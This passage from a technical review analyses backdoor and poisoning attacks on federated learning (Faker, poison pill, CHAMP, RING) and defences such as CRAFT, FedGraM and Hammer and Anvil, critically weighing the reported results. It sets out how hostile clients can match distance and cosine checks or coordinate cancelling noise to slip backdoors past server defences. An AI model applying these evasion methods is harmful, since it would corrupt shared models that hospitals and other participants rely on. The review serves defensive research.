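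FLTrust was much more robust in other settings. On MNIST digits with 20% of clients hostile, no disguised attack raised its error above 0.11. On Fashion-MNIST with 10% hostile, its highest error was 0.15, compared with 0.12 without an attack. Guo and colleagues suggest that the disguise works better on more complex models. But on CIFAR-10 with the larger VGG-11 network, FLTrust's error rose by between 0.13 and 0.25, less than the 0.23 to 0.41 in the table.

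The reported results may also overstate the attack's effectiveness, because they are for the most effective of six tested ways of choosing and changing the pill during training. A real attacker would have to commit to one without seeing the final error rates of all six.

An ablation on evenly spread Fashion-MNIST data tests whether an attacker really has to match both signals:

| Attack and defence | Distance matched | Cosine matched | Both matched |
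|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-flipping, Multi-Krum | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Trim attack, Multi-Krum | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Trim attack, FLTrust | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Sign-flipping, median | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Matching both cosine similarity and L2 norm was far more effective against Multi-Krum. Against the coordinate-wise median, which doesn't limit an update's overall L2 norm, the attack worked best when it matched only cosine similarity.

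In the FLTrust row, adding the distance adjustment to the cosine adjustment raised the error from 0.10 to 0.58, although it should have made almost no difference. The distance adjustment multiplies the whole update by a positive number, and FLTrust cancels that multiplication by rescaling every update to the length of the server's update. Random variation or a different choice of pill may explain the increase.

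Guo and colleagues also built DSTrust, a defence against their own attack. It weights each client by the cosine similarity between the client's update and the server's, divided by the distance between the two updates. On evenly spread data, the disguised trim attack still produced an error of 0.63, while the other three attacks produced errors of 0.17 or less.

Dividing by distance may help an attacker whose update is more typical than an honest one. In the earlier example, FLTrust gave a hostile update with a cosine of 0.89 about 2.8 times the weight of an honest one. DSTrust would give it 17 times the weight, because the hostile update is also closer to the reference (a distance of 0.5, compared with 3 for the honest one).

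### CHAMP

*Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) presents CHAMP, an attack that requires no knowledge of the server's rule or the other clients' updates. The attacker's only feedback is the shared model that the server publishes after each round. CHAMP uses that model's answers to estimate whether the previous hostile update had any influence. If it apparently had none, CHAMP keeps the next update closer to the current shared model; otherwise, it puts more emphasis on the backdoor.

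McGaughey and colleagues tested ten clients, one of them hostile. The data was spread evenly across the clients, and all ten took part in every round. The trigger was a white 3 × 3 pixel square. The table compares attack success rates for ordinary data poisoning and CHAMP.

| Defence | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, CHAMP | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, CHAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.1% | 100% |
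| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 99.2% | 1.4% | 83.0% |
| Bulyan | 0% | 96.1% | 0.8% | 82.1% |
| AlignIns | 0.2% | 98.4% | 2.5% | 33.6% |
| Robust learning rate | 29.9% | 99.8% | 26.2% | 97.4% |
| Median | 24.3% | 20.4% | 18.4% | 29.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 28.4% | 26.2% | 23.1% | 37.4% |
| Geometric median | 99.8% | 98.0% | 43.4% | 45.7% |
| FoolsGold | 98.8% | 98.6% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| *None* | *99.2%* | – | *50.6%* | – |

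AlignIns filters by direction, and the robust learning rate reduces the influence of updates that disagree with the rest. Across the nine defences and two datasets, CHAMP raised the attack success rate by an average of 47 percentage points. Most of the gain came against defences that select clients. FoolsGold and the geometric median hardly restrained the ordinary attack, so CHAMP had little room to improve on it.

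On CIFAR-10, CHAMP was more effective against Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan than ordinary poisoning was against plain averaging. Multi-Krum averaged only three updates in this experiment, so a selected malicious update had a third of the weight, compared with a tenth under plain averaging. Krum selects a single update, so a malicious one had all the weight if selected.

CHAMP sometimes lowered ordinary accuracy. Under Krum on Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 81.7% with CHAMP and 88.2% with the ordinary attack. An operator who knew what accuracy to expect might notice such a drop.

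The evidence that CHAMP matches both signals is weaker than its success rates suggest. McGaughey and colleagues tried three measures of how close the attacker's model is to the previous shared model: L2 distance, cosine similarity and Huber loss, which resembles squared distance for small differences and absolute distance for large ones. The L2 distance between those two models is the length of the update, so the L2 version mainly keeps the update short.

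The cosine version brought no real gain over the ordinary attack against four of the five defences where CHAMP did best. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 1.5% to 3.6% against Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and AlignIns, compared with 0.8% to 3.1% for the ordinary attack. This is probably because the cosine between whole models barely changes with an update's direction.

The main results use the version that McGaughey and colleagues considered best for each defence, although an attacker who does not know the defence could not choose this way. The advantage is modest on CIFAR-10, where the chosen versions have an average success rate of 62% across the nine defences, compared with 56% for Huber loss alone and 18% for ordinary poisoning. The versions can differ much more in individual cases. With a 5 × 5 trigger against the robust learning rate, the L2 version succeeded 94.7% of the time and the Huber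 version 3.2%.

Unlike FLAME, none of the nine defences combines an explicit length limit with a separate direction test. Krum's distance depends on both length and direction, but it can favour an update because it is short, as in the earlier example of a reversed update.

### RING

RING applies where clients add random noise to their updates for privacy. Several malicious clients coordinate their noise so that it cancels when the server sums their updates. Each malicious update then looks like an honest update with noise, and the full strength of the backdoor appears only in the sum. The attackers must control the software on their devices and take part in the same round. They don't need to know whether the server has a defence.

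*Your Privacy My Cloak* compares RING with two simpler attacks. In the "opt-in" baseline, hostile clients add ordinary privacy noise, which hides the backdoor but weakens it. In the "opt-out" baseline, they omit the noise, which keeps the backdoor strong but makes their updates stand out.

The main tests used three image datasets and one tweet dataset, all non-IID. Each round included 30 of 120 clients, and six of the 30 were malicious. Against six defences, RING's average success rate was 90.3%, compared with 57.5% for the opt-in baseline and 51.9% for the opt-out baseline. The baselines' results also varied more, with standard deviations of 39 and 47 points, compared with 14 for RING.

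The table gives the success rates on MNIST with a privacy parameter ε of 5.

| Defence | Opt-in | Opt-out | RING |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 95.6% | 10.7% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 77.5% | 100% | 100% |
| FLAME | 69.3% | 11.4% | 100% |
| MESAS | 79.6% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| FreqFed | 12.1% | 100% | 100% |
| FLShield | 82.2% | 91.9% | 100% |

MESAS uses six statistics, including distance and cosine. DeepSight examines how the models behave, FreqFed looks for patterns in the frequencies of their parameters, and FLShield has clients evaluate one another's models. Against RING, FLAME kept 92% of the hostile updates but only 44% of the honest ones.

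Each defence in the table fairly often lets through at least one of the two baselines. An attacker who knew the defence and picked the better baseline would average 93% on this dataset, compared with 99.7% for RING. Much of RING's advantage here is that the attacker doesn't need to know which baseline to choose.

The tweet results add little to the case for RING. Ordinary accuracy was mostly between 55% and 65% on a task where guessing gives 50%, and both baseline attacks already succeeded about 99% of the time against every defence except FLAME.

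RING needs enough privacy noise to conceal its malicious updates. When the noise on MNIST was weaker (ε of 10), its success rate fell to 14% against Multi-Krum and 11% against FLAME and FreqFed, while the opt-out baseline still succeeded about 100% of the time against Multi-Krum and FreqFed. Stronger noise (ε of 0.5) ruined the model's ordinary accuracy, so a backdoor in it would hardly matter.

The attack is also easier to detect with only two colluders, because their noise vectors must be exact opposites. On MNIST with two colluders, MESAS accepted 5% of the malicious updates, and the attack's success rate was 4% under MESAS and 83% under FLAME. With four colluders, the success rate was 93% under MESAS and 100% under FLAME.

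Larger groups are less conspicuous, but their updates still do not fully match honest ones. For m colluders whose noise cancels as a group, the cosine between any two of their noise vectors is about

−1/(m − 1)

which is −0.2 for six, far larger in size than chance would produce in a big model. If noise makes up most of each update, a server that looked for unusually negative cosines could in principle notice the group.

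Filtering out some of the colluders also disrupts the cancellation, but only partly. By the paper's approximation, if the server keeps 80% of the updates from a group of six, the squared length of the leftover noise is about a sixth of what it would be with ordinary privacy noise.

### Which conditions are realistic

| Attack | Goal | Hostile clients in the main tests | Knowledge or control needed |
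|---|---|---|---|
| Faker | Lower accuracy | 20 of 100, acting separately | The server's defence |
| Poison pill | Lower accuracy | 10 of 50, or 6 of 30, sharing data | The compromised clients' data and updates |
| CHAMP | Backdoor | 1 of 10 | The published model |
| RING | Backdoor | 6 of 30 in each round, coordinating their noise | The software that adds privacy noise |

An attacker could conceivably control 10% to 20% of clients with fake accounts or in a small consortium, but that is far above Shejwalkar and colleagues' ceiling of 0.01% for attackers who take over real phones. Of the four attacks, only Faker has results for a 1% share, where it had little effect on defences that check both signals.

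Needing to know the defence is a smaller obstacle. An attacker might learn it from published documentation or open-source code, and the other three attacks don't require that knowledge.

RING needs colluding clients in the same round, which is a serious obstacle in a large system. If 0.01% of phones are hostile and the server picks 50 at random, two hostile phones end up in the same round about once in 80,000 rounds, far more rounds than a normal training run has. But if 10% of the accounts are fake, an average round contains five. RING also requires the clients, not the server, to add the noise.

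Of these attacks, CHAMP requires the least access: a single client and the global model, which every participant receives. But the client has to take part often enough for the feedback to be useful, which rules out most phones but suits a group of ten hospitals. Hospitals' data would be less evenly distributed than the data in these tests. That could make a malicious update harder to detect, but also make it harder for the attacker to tell whether its last update was accepted.

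## Further information that can expose updates matching both signals

Besides an update's length and direction, a server can use finer measurements of the update, the client's earlier submissions, or the model's behaviour on trusted examples. It can also assume that some malicious updates will get through and repair the shared model afterwards. Each approach stops some attacks that norm and cosine miss, but most also give an adaptive attacker something new to imitate.

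### Measuring each layer separately

An update's distance from the mean, measured across a whole network, mostly reflects the largest layers. Suppose a network has a convolutional layer with 10,000 parameters and a dense layer with a million, and an honest update typically differs from the mean by 0.003 in each parameter. The honest update's distance from the mean is then 0.3 in the convolutional layer, 3 in the dense layer and 3.01 overall. If an attacker increases the distance in the convolutional layer to 1.5, five times the usual value, the overall distance rises only to 3.35.

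*Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) applies rules such as Krum to each layer separately and joins the results. It also replaces L2 distance with cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). Cosine distance ignores length, so the method clips updates to the median norm. On image classification, it improved accuracy by up to 16% over the same rules applied to whole updates, with little extra computation.

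A rule with a guarantee like Krum's provably keeps that guarantee when applied layer by layer, but the proof assumes that honest updates all come from the same distribution, so it does not cover non-IID data. Layerwise Krum can take different layers from different clients, so an attacker can influence the model by getting a single layer selected.

García-Márquez and colleagues focus mainly on attackers whose updates are close to random. An adaptive attacker could instead keep each layer's norm and cosine within the range of honest updates. In a model with ten layers and a million parameters, this constrains only 20 numbers, so the attacker can still choose among almost all directions.

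### Checking a random subset of parameters

Wang and colleagues propose "similarity of partial parameters" as a defense against their own Faker attack. After all the clients have submitted their models, the server picks about half of the parameters at random and computes similarity on those alone. The attacker therefore cannot tailor its model to the selected parameters in advance.

The method works well against a concentrated change. In the earlier example from *Cronus*, an attacker shifts a single parameter by 3, while an honest update's total distance of 3 from the mean is spread across the parameters. In a random half of the parameters, the honest distance is about 2.1. The attacker's distance is 3 if that half includes the altered parameter and 0 otherwise, so the server has a chance to catch the attack in about half of all rounds.

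A change spread evenly over the parameters survives this check. For an update u and a reference r, a random half contains about half of the dot product and half of each squared length. The cosine on that half is therefore approximately

(u·r/2) / ((‖u‖/√2)(‖r‖/√2)) = cos(u, r)

With a million parameters of similar size, using only a random half typically changes the cosine by about 0.001. Every client's norm shrinks by the same factor, √2, so the comparison between clients does not change. Smaller subsets do not help, because they add random error for honest and malicious updates alike.

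Partial similarity nevertheless performed well in the reported tests. On MNIST, with 20 of 100 clients malicious, it lowered the error under the Faker attack from 0.90 to 0.10 for FLTrust and from 0.43 to 0.10 for FLAME, close to their errors without an attack. With half of the clients malicious, the errors with partial similarity were 0.12 for FLTrust and 0.13 for FLAME.

These results are hard to reconcile with how Faker works. In the main experiments, Faker used one factor for a single layer and another for the remaining layers. A random half of the parameters contains about half of each group, so the balance between the groups should stay about the same. The FLTrust result is especially puzzling because Faker's positive factors keep the cosine with the honest model positive on every subset, so FLTrust should usually still accept the attack.

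Wang and colleagues also compared partial similarity with a defence that tests each model on clean data and rejects those with abnormal errors. The two defences had identical error rates, to two decimal places, in all 54 comparisons. This could happen if both rejected the same models in otherwise identical training runs. On MNIST, partial similarity took about 0.015 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for the clean-data defence, but its success needs to be tested independently. Wang and colleagues call the experiments preliminary.

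### How an update responds to compression

Many systems compress updates to save bandwidth, and the information lost depends on the pattern of values in the update. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* uses this loss to detect malicious updates. In its defence, CRAFT, the server does the following:

1. It puts each parameter on a common scale, using the median and spread of that parameter across clients.
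2. It compresses and decompresses each scaled update itself, so clients cannot report false measurements.
3. It records five numbers, called a footprint: the relative error, the mean squared error, the cosine between the update before and after compression, the change in the share of near-zero entries, and the compression ratio.
4. It finds the smallest region, centred on one client's footprint, that contains more than half of the clients.
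5. It weights each client by its distance from the centre and takes a weighted median of every parameter.

If d is a client's distance from the centre divided by the radius of that region, its weight is

1 / (1 + (2d)⁴)

A client halfway to the edge of the majority region gets a weight of 0.5, one at the edge gets 0.06, and one at twice the radius gets 0.004. Some honest clients inside the region therefore lose most of their influence.

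Footprints can distinguish updates with the same norms and pairwise cosines because they depend on the individual entries, which a rotation can change. In tests with IID data and nine hostile clients out of 25, CRAFT had the best accuracy in seven of 18 combinations of dataset and untargeted attack, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. Under the Min-Max attack on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary median. CRAFT also ends with a median, so its weights probably account for most of that difference.

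It is less clear that compression reveals anything a good geometric test would miss. DnC, which looks for suspicious directions among the updates and removes the clients that score highest along them, was best in eight of the 18 combinations. However, unlike CRAFT, DnC requires the number of hostile clients, or at least a reliable upper limit.

The paper argues that an attack too weak to change the footprint is also too weak to do much damage. This is plausible for one round, but small shifts can accumulate over many rounds. CRAFT withstood PoisonedFL, which relies on this accumulation, with 56.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 10% for plain averaging. But that version of PoisonedFL was not designed to imitate honest footprints.

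In the only adaptive test, the attacker could change just the strength of a reversed update. This made little difference on CIFAR-10 but did more damage on Fashion-MNIST, where malicious clients occasionally gained noticeable weight. A stronger attacker could run the same compressor and adjust the entries of its update until all five numbers looked ordinary, although it would have to estimate the scaling from its own clients' updates.

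Non-IID data also weakened the signal. Under the Min-Max attack, more uneven data raised the attackers' combined weight from 0.28% to 1.21%, still far below their 36% share of clients. CRAFT increased the server's time per round on CIFAR-10 from 0.40 to 1.35 seconds.

### Comparing a client with its past

A client that suddenly turns hostile may submit a model unlike its earlier ones. *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Buyukates and colleagues, 2023) uses this in the first stage of a two-stage defence. The server computes the cosine similarity of each client's model to that client's last submitted model and to the previous shared model. If every similarity is above a threshold, the server accepts all the clients, which avoids discarding honest ones in rounds without an attack. To save storage and computation, the server can compare only the second-to-last layer.

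One low cosine triggers the second stage, which measures the L2 distance between each client's model and the previous shared model. If μ is the mean of these distances and σ their standard deviation, the server removes every client whose distance exceeds μ + λσ. Assuming that the distances follow a normal distribution, the chance of removing an honest client is at most

e^(−λ²/2) / (λ√(2π))

This is 0.15% when λ is 3 and 2.7% when λ is 2.

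However, the attackers' own distances raise both μ and σ. If a share p of the clients is hostile, with equal distances, and the honest distances barely vary, the hostile clients lie at most √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the mean, which is 3 when a tenth of the clients are hostile and 2 when a fifth are. With λ set to 3, such a group can escape removal once it makes up a tenth of the clients, no matter how long its updates are.

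The first stage has the same weakness as FLAME and Multi-metrics. It computes the cosine on whole models or layers, so reversing a short update barely changes the cosine.

Han and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt, but suggest that the second stage would resist adaptive attacks because attackers cannot see other clients' models. However, the second stage measures only the length of a client's update. An attacker knows the length of its own update exactly and can estimate the range of honest lengths from its own data.

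Comparing each client with its own past updates, as KeTS does, avoids flagging clients whose data is unusual but stable. It also misses a client that has pursued the same backdoor since its first round. A server could instead treat a persistent push in one direction as suspicious, since PoisonedFL depends on one. But an honest hospital with unusual patients would also keep pushing the model in the same direction, and the server cannot tell from the update history alone whether that push is useful or harmful.

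### Making the reference unpredictable

Past information can also help the attacker. Centred clipping uses the previous aggregate as its reference, and Özfatura and colleagues defeated it by building their attack around that known vector. Their remedy, sequential centred clipping, changes the reference several times within a round:

1. The server ranks clients by cosine similarity to the current reference and divides the ranking into groups of similar clients.
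2. It draws one client at random from each group to form a bucket, and repeats this until it has used every client.
3. It averages the first bucket and clips the distance between that average and the reference.
4. The result becomes the reference for the next bucket. After the last bucket, it is the new aggregate.

If hostile clients send identical updates, those updates are adjacent in the ranking and usually fall into the same group, so each bucket gets at most one of them. The attackers also cannot predict which honest clients will have changed the reference before their own bucket is processed.

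Özfatura and colleagues tested buckets of three with five hostile clients out of 25. On CIFAR-10, with momentum set to 0.9, accuracy was close to the attack-free level. Clipping twice fully restored accuracy under their own attack, but it did no better than ordinary centred clipping against the other attacks.

They acknowledge that the method weakens when hostile clients fall into several groups, because one bucket can then contain two or more groups. This can happen by chance when honest updates vary widely, or an adaptive attacker could cause it by giving its clients different cosines with the reference.

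The formula can also let the last bucket erase the effect of the earlier ones. This happens if the last bucket's average lies within the clipping radius, because it then replaces the reference completely. A hostile client in a final bucket of three would have 1/3 of the weight, compared with 1/25 under plain averaging. A small radius prevents this but slows learning.

As with any changing reference in a large model, the attacker can still find a direction nearly perpendicular to the reference. Hiding the reference mainly makes it harder for the attacker to judge how far it can push its update before the server clips it.

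### Testing the model on trusted examples

A server can also test how the clients' models respond to real inputs. *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with one trusted example per class, whereas FLTrust uses about 100 examples in total.

The server feeds the examples through each client's model and records the embedding of each one, which is the list of numbers that the model's final decision layers receive. A useful model gives different classes clearly different embeddings. The server rescales every embedding to length 1 and puts the cosines between all pairs into a table called a Gram matrix. With K classes, the norm of this matrix is

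√(K + 2 × the sum of the squared cosines over all pairs)

For ten classes, the norm is √10 ≈ 3.16 if the embeddings are all perpendicular and 10 if they are identical. The server removes the 30% of clients with the highest norms and averages the rest. FedGraM still relies on cosine similarity, but it compares the model's internal responses to different inputs instead of updates.

For a small update u, the embedding of an input changes by approximately Ju, where the matrix J describes how each number in the embedding changes with each parameter. Rotating u preserves its length but generally changes Ju. A behavioural test can therefore separate updates that no geometric comparison can distinguish.

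The test covers only the chosen inputs. If ten examples each produce 500 numbers, an update that satisfies 5,000 conditions will, to a first approximation, leave all of those numbers unchanged. In a model with a million parameters, at least 995,000 independent directions remain open to the update. The attacker doesn't know the server's examples, but clean examples would not normally activate a backdoor. Wu and colleagues designed FedGraM for untargeted attacks.

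The FedGraM experiments used 500 clients, a tenth of which took part in each round. On moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data, raising the share of malicious clients from 5% to 15% under the Min-Max attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy from 70.7% to 50.8%, while FedGraM's stayed at about 73%. These figures are the highest accuracies reached during training, so they do not reflect any later decline. FedGraM also needs the server to hold examples from nearly all classes. When the server had examples from half of the classes or fewer, FedGraM did not reliably stop the Min-Sum attack on any of the three datasets.

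Wu and colleagues then attacked their own defence with hostile clients that trained their models to push the embeddings of all inputs apart, even those from the same class. The resulting models appeared to separate classes well but could not classify anything. The table shows the shared model's accuracy when the server averaged the remaining clients' models in two ways.

| Dataset | Spread of data | FedGraM, then plain averaging | FedGraM, then trimmed mean |
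|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fairly even | 22.0% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Uneven | 40.5% | 65.8% |
| SVHN house numbers | Fairly even | 35.0% | 93.2% |
| SVHN house numbers | Uneven | 43.6% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fairly even | 5.4% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Uneven | 11.7% | 37.8% |

To pass the behavioural test, the attackers had to submit models that differed greatly from honest ones, and the trimmed mean limited the damage. This is a good reason to combine behavioural and geometric checks. But the attackers did not try to stay close to honest updates, so the results do not show how much harm they could do while passing both checks.

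### Repairing the model after aggregation

The server can also try to remove a backdoor after it has entered the shared model. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines this with inspection of individual updates. It describes an attack by its deviation δ, the L2 distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. Outlier detection and robust averaging work best when δ is large, while fine-tuning on clean data works best when δ is small, because it can then remove the backdoor without badly disturbing the rest of the model.

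Suppose inspection stops every backdoor whose deviation δ is above δ₁, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with δ below δ₂. An attack can succeed only if its δ falls in the gap between δ₂ and δ₁. If δ₁ is 2 and δ₂ is 1.5, the attacker can aim for 1.7. If δ₂ is instead 2.5, there is no gap. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that some pair of defences leaves no gap.

They first examined defences without this pairing. Their attacker knows the server's rule, its settings and every honest update before submitting anything. They designed attacks on 13 defences and tested seven of them on CIFAR-10. All seven failed when at most four of the 20 clients were hostile, and three failed with only one hostile client. They argue that the attacks should also work on the other six, because those defences rely on similar principles or include a component that the attacks had already broken.

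They then added fine-tuning after aggregation. In the next table, a defence counts as broken when the attack success rate exceeds 50%. The last two columns give results at the breaking point, or with eight hostile clients if the defence did not break.

| Inspection method | Hostile clients needed without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning | Attack success with fine-tuning | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
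| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Repeated median of means | 2 | 2 | 94.3% | 81.2% |

The three combinations that held also held on non-IID CIFAR-10 and on MNIST. Holding is a weak standard, though, because a backdoor that works on 35.5% of the attacker's inputs could still be useful to them. The defences also reduced ordinary accuracy from the 84.6% measured with eight hostile clients and no defence.

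Fine-tuning used 2,000 clean examples, or 4% of the training data. The average client held slightly more, so the server effectively needs the data of one trusted participant. That may be realistic for a group of hospitals in which one acts as the server. More data helped only slightly. The server cannot measure the success rate of a backdoor it does not know about, so it keeps the version of the model with the best ordinary accuracy. In all 12 combinations tested, this was also the most accurate version with an attack success rate below 50%.

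The evidence for complete coverage is weaker than the theory suggests. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on the inspection method is also the best attack on the combination, because it has the largest deviation that can pass inspection. This assumes that only the size of the deviation determines whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor. Direction should matter too, since fine-tuning on ordinary examples may hardly affect parameters that matter only for unusual inputs. An attacker who chose such a direction might need less deviation than the theory predicts, and the experiments did not include an attack designed to do this.

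Fine-tuning works under secure aggregation because it needs only the combined model. But norm clipping, the inspection method best suited to secure aggregation, failed against four hostile clients even with fine-tuning.

### Information, cost and remaining weakness

| Remedy | Added information | Main cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layerwise cosine | Direction within each layer | Little extra computation | An attacker can match every layer |
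| Similarity of partial parameters | Similarity on parameters chosen after submission | Very little computation | Evenly spread changes look the same on a random subset |
| Compression footprints | How the update's entries respond to compression | About one extra second per round on CIFAR-10 | An attacker may be able to imitate the footprint, and non-IID data weaken the signal |
| Cross-round checks | The client's earlier model | Stored models and clients that return regularly | Consistent attackers can resemble honest clients with unusual data |
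| Sequential centred clipping | None; it hides the reference from attackers | Clipping in several successive steps | Several attackers can end up in one bucket |
| FedGraM | Responses to one trusted example per class | Running every client's model and discarding 30% of clients | Clean examples do not reveal hidden triggers |
| Hammer and Anvil | Clean data for repairing the shared model | 2,000 trusted examples, extra training and some accuracy | Complete coverage depends on an unproved conjecture |
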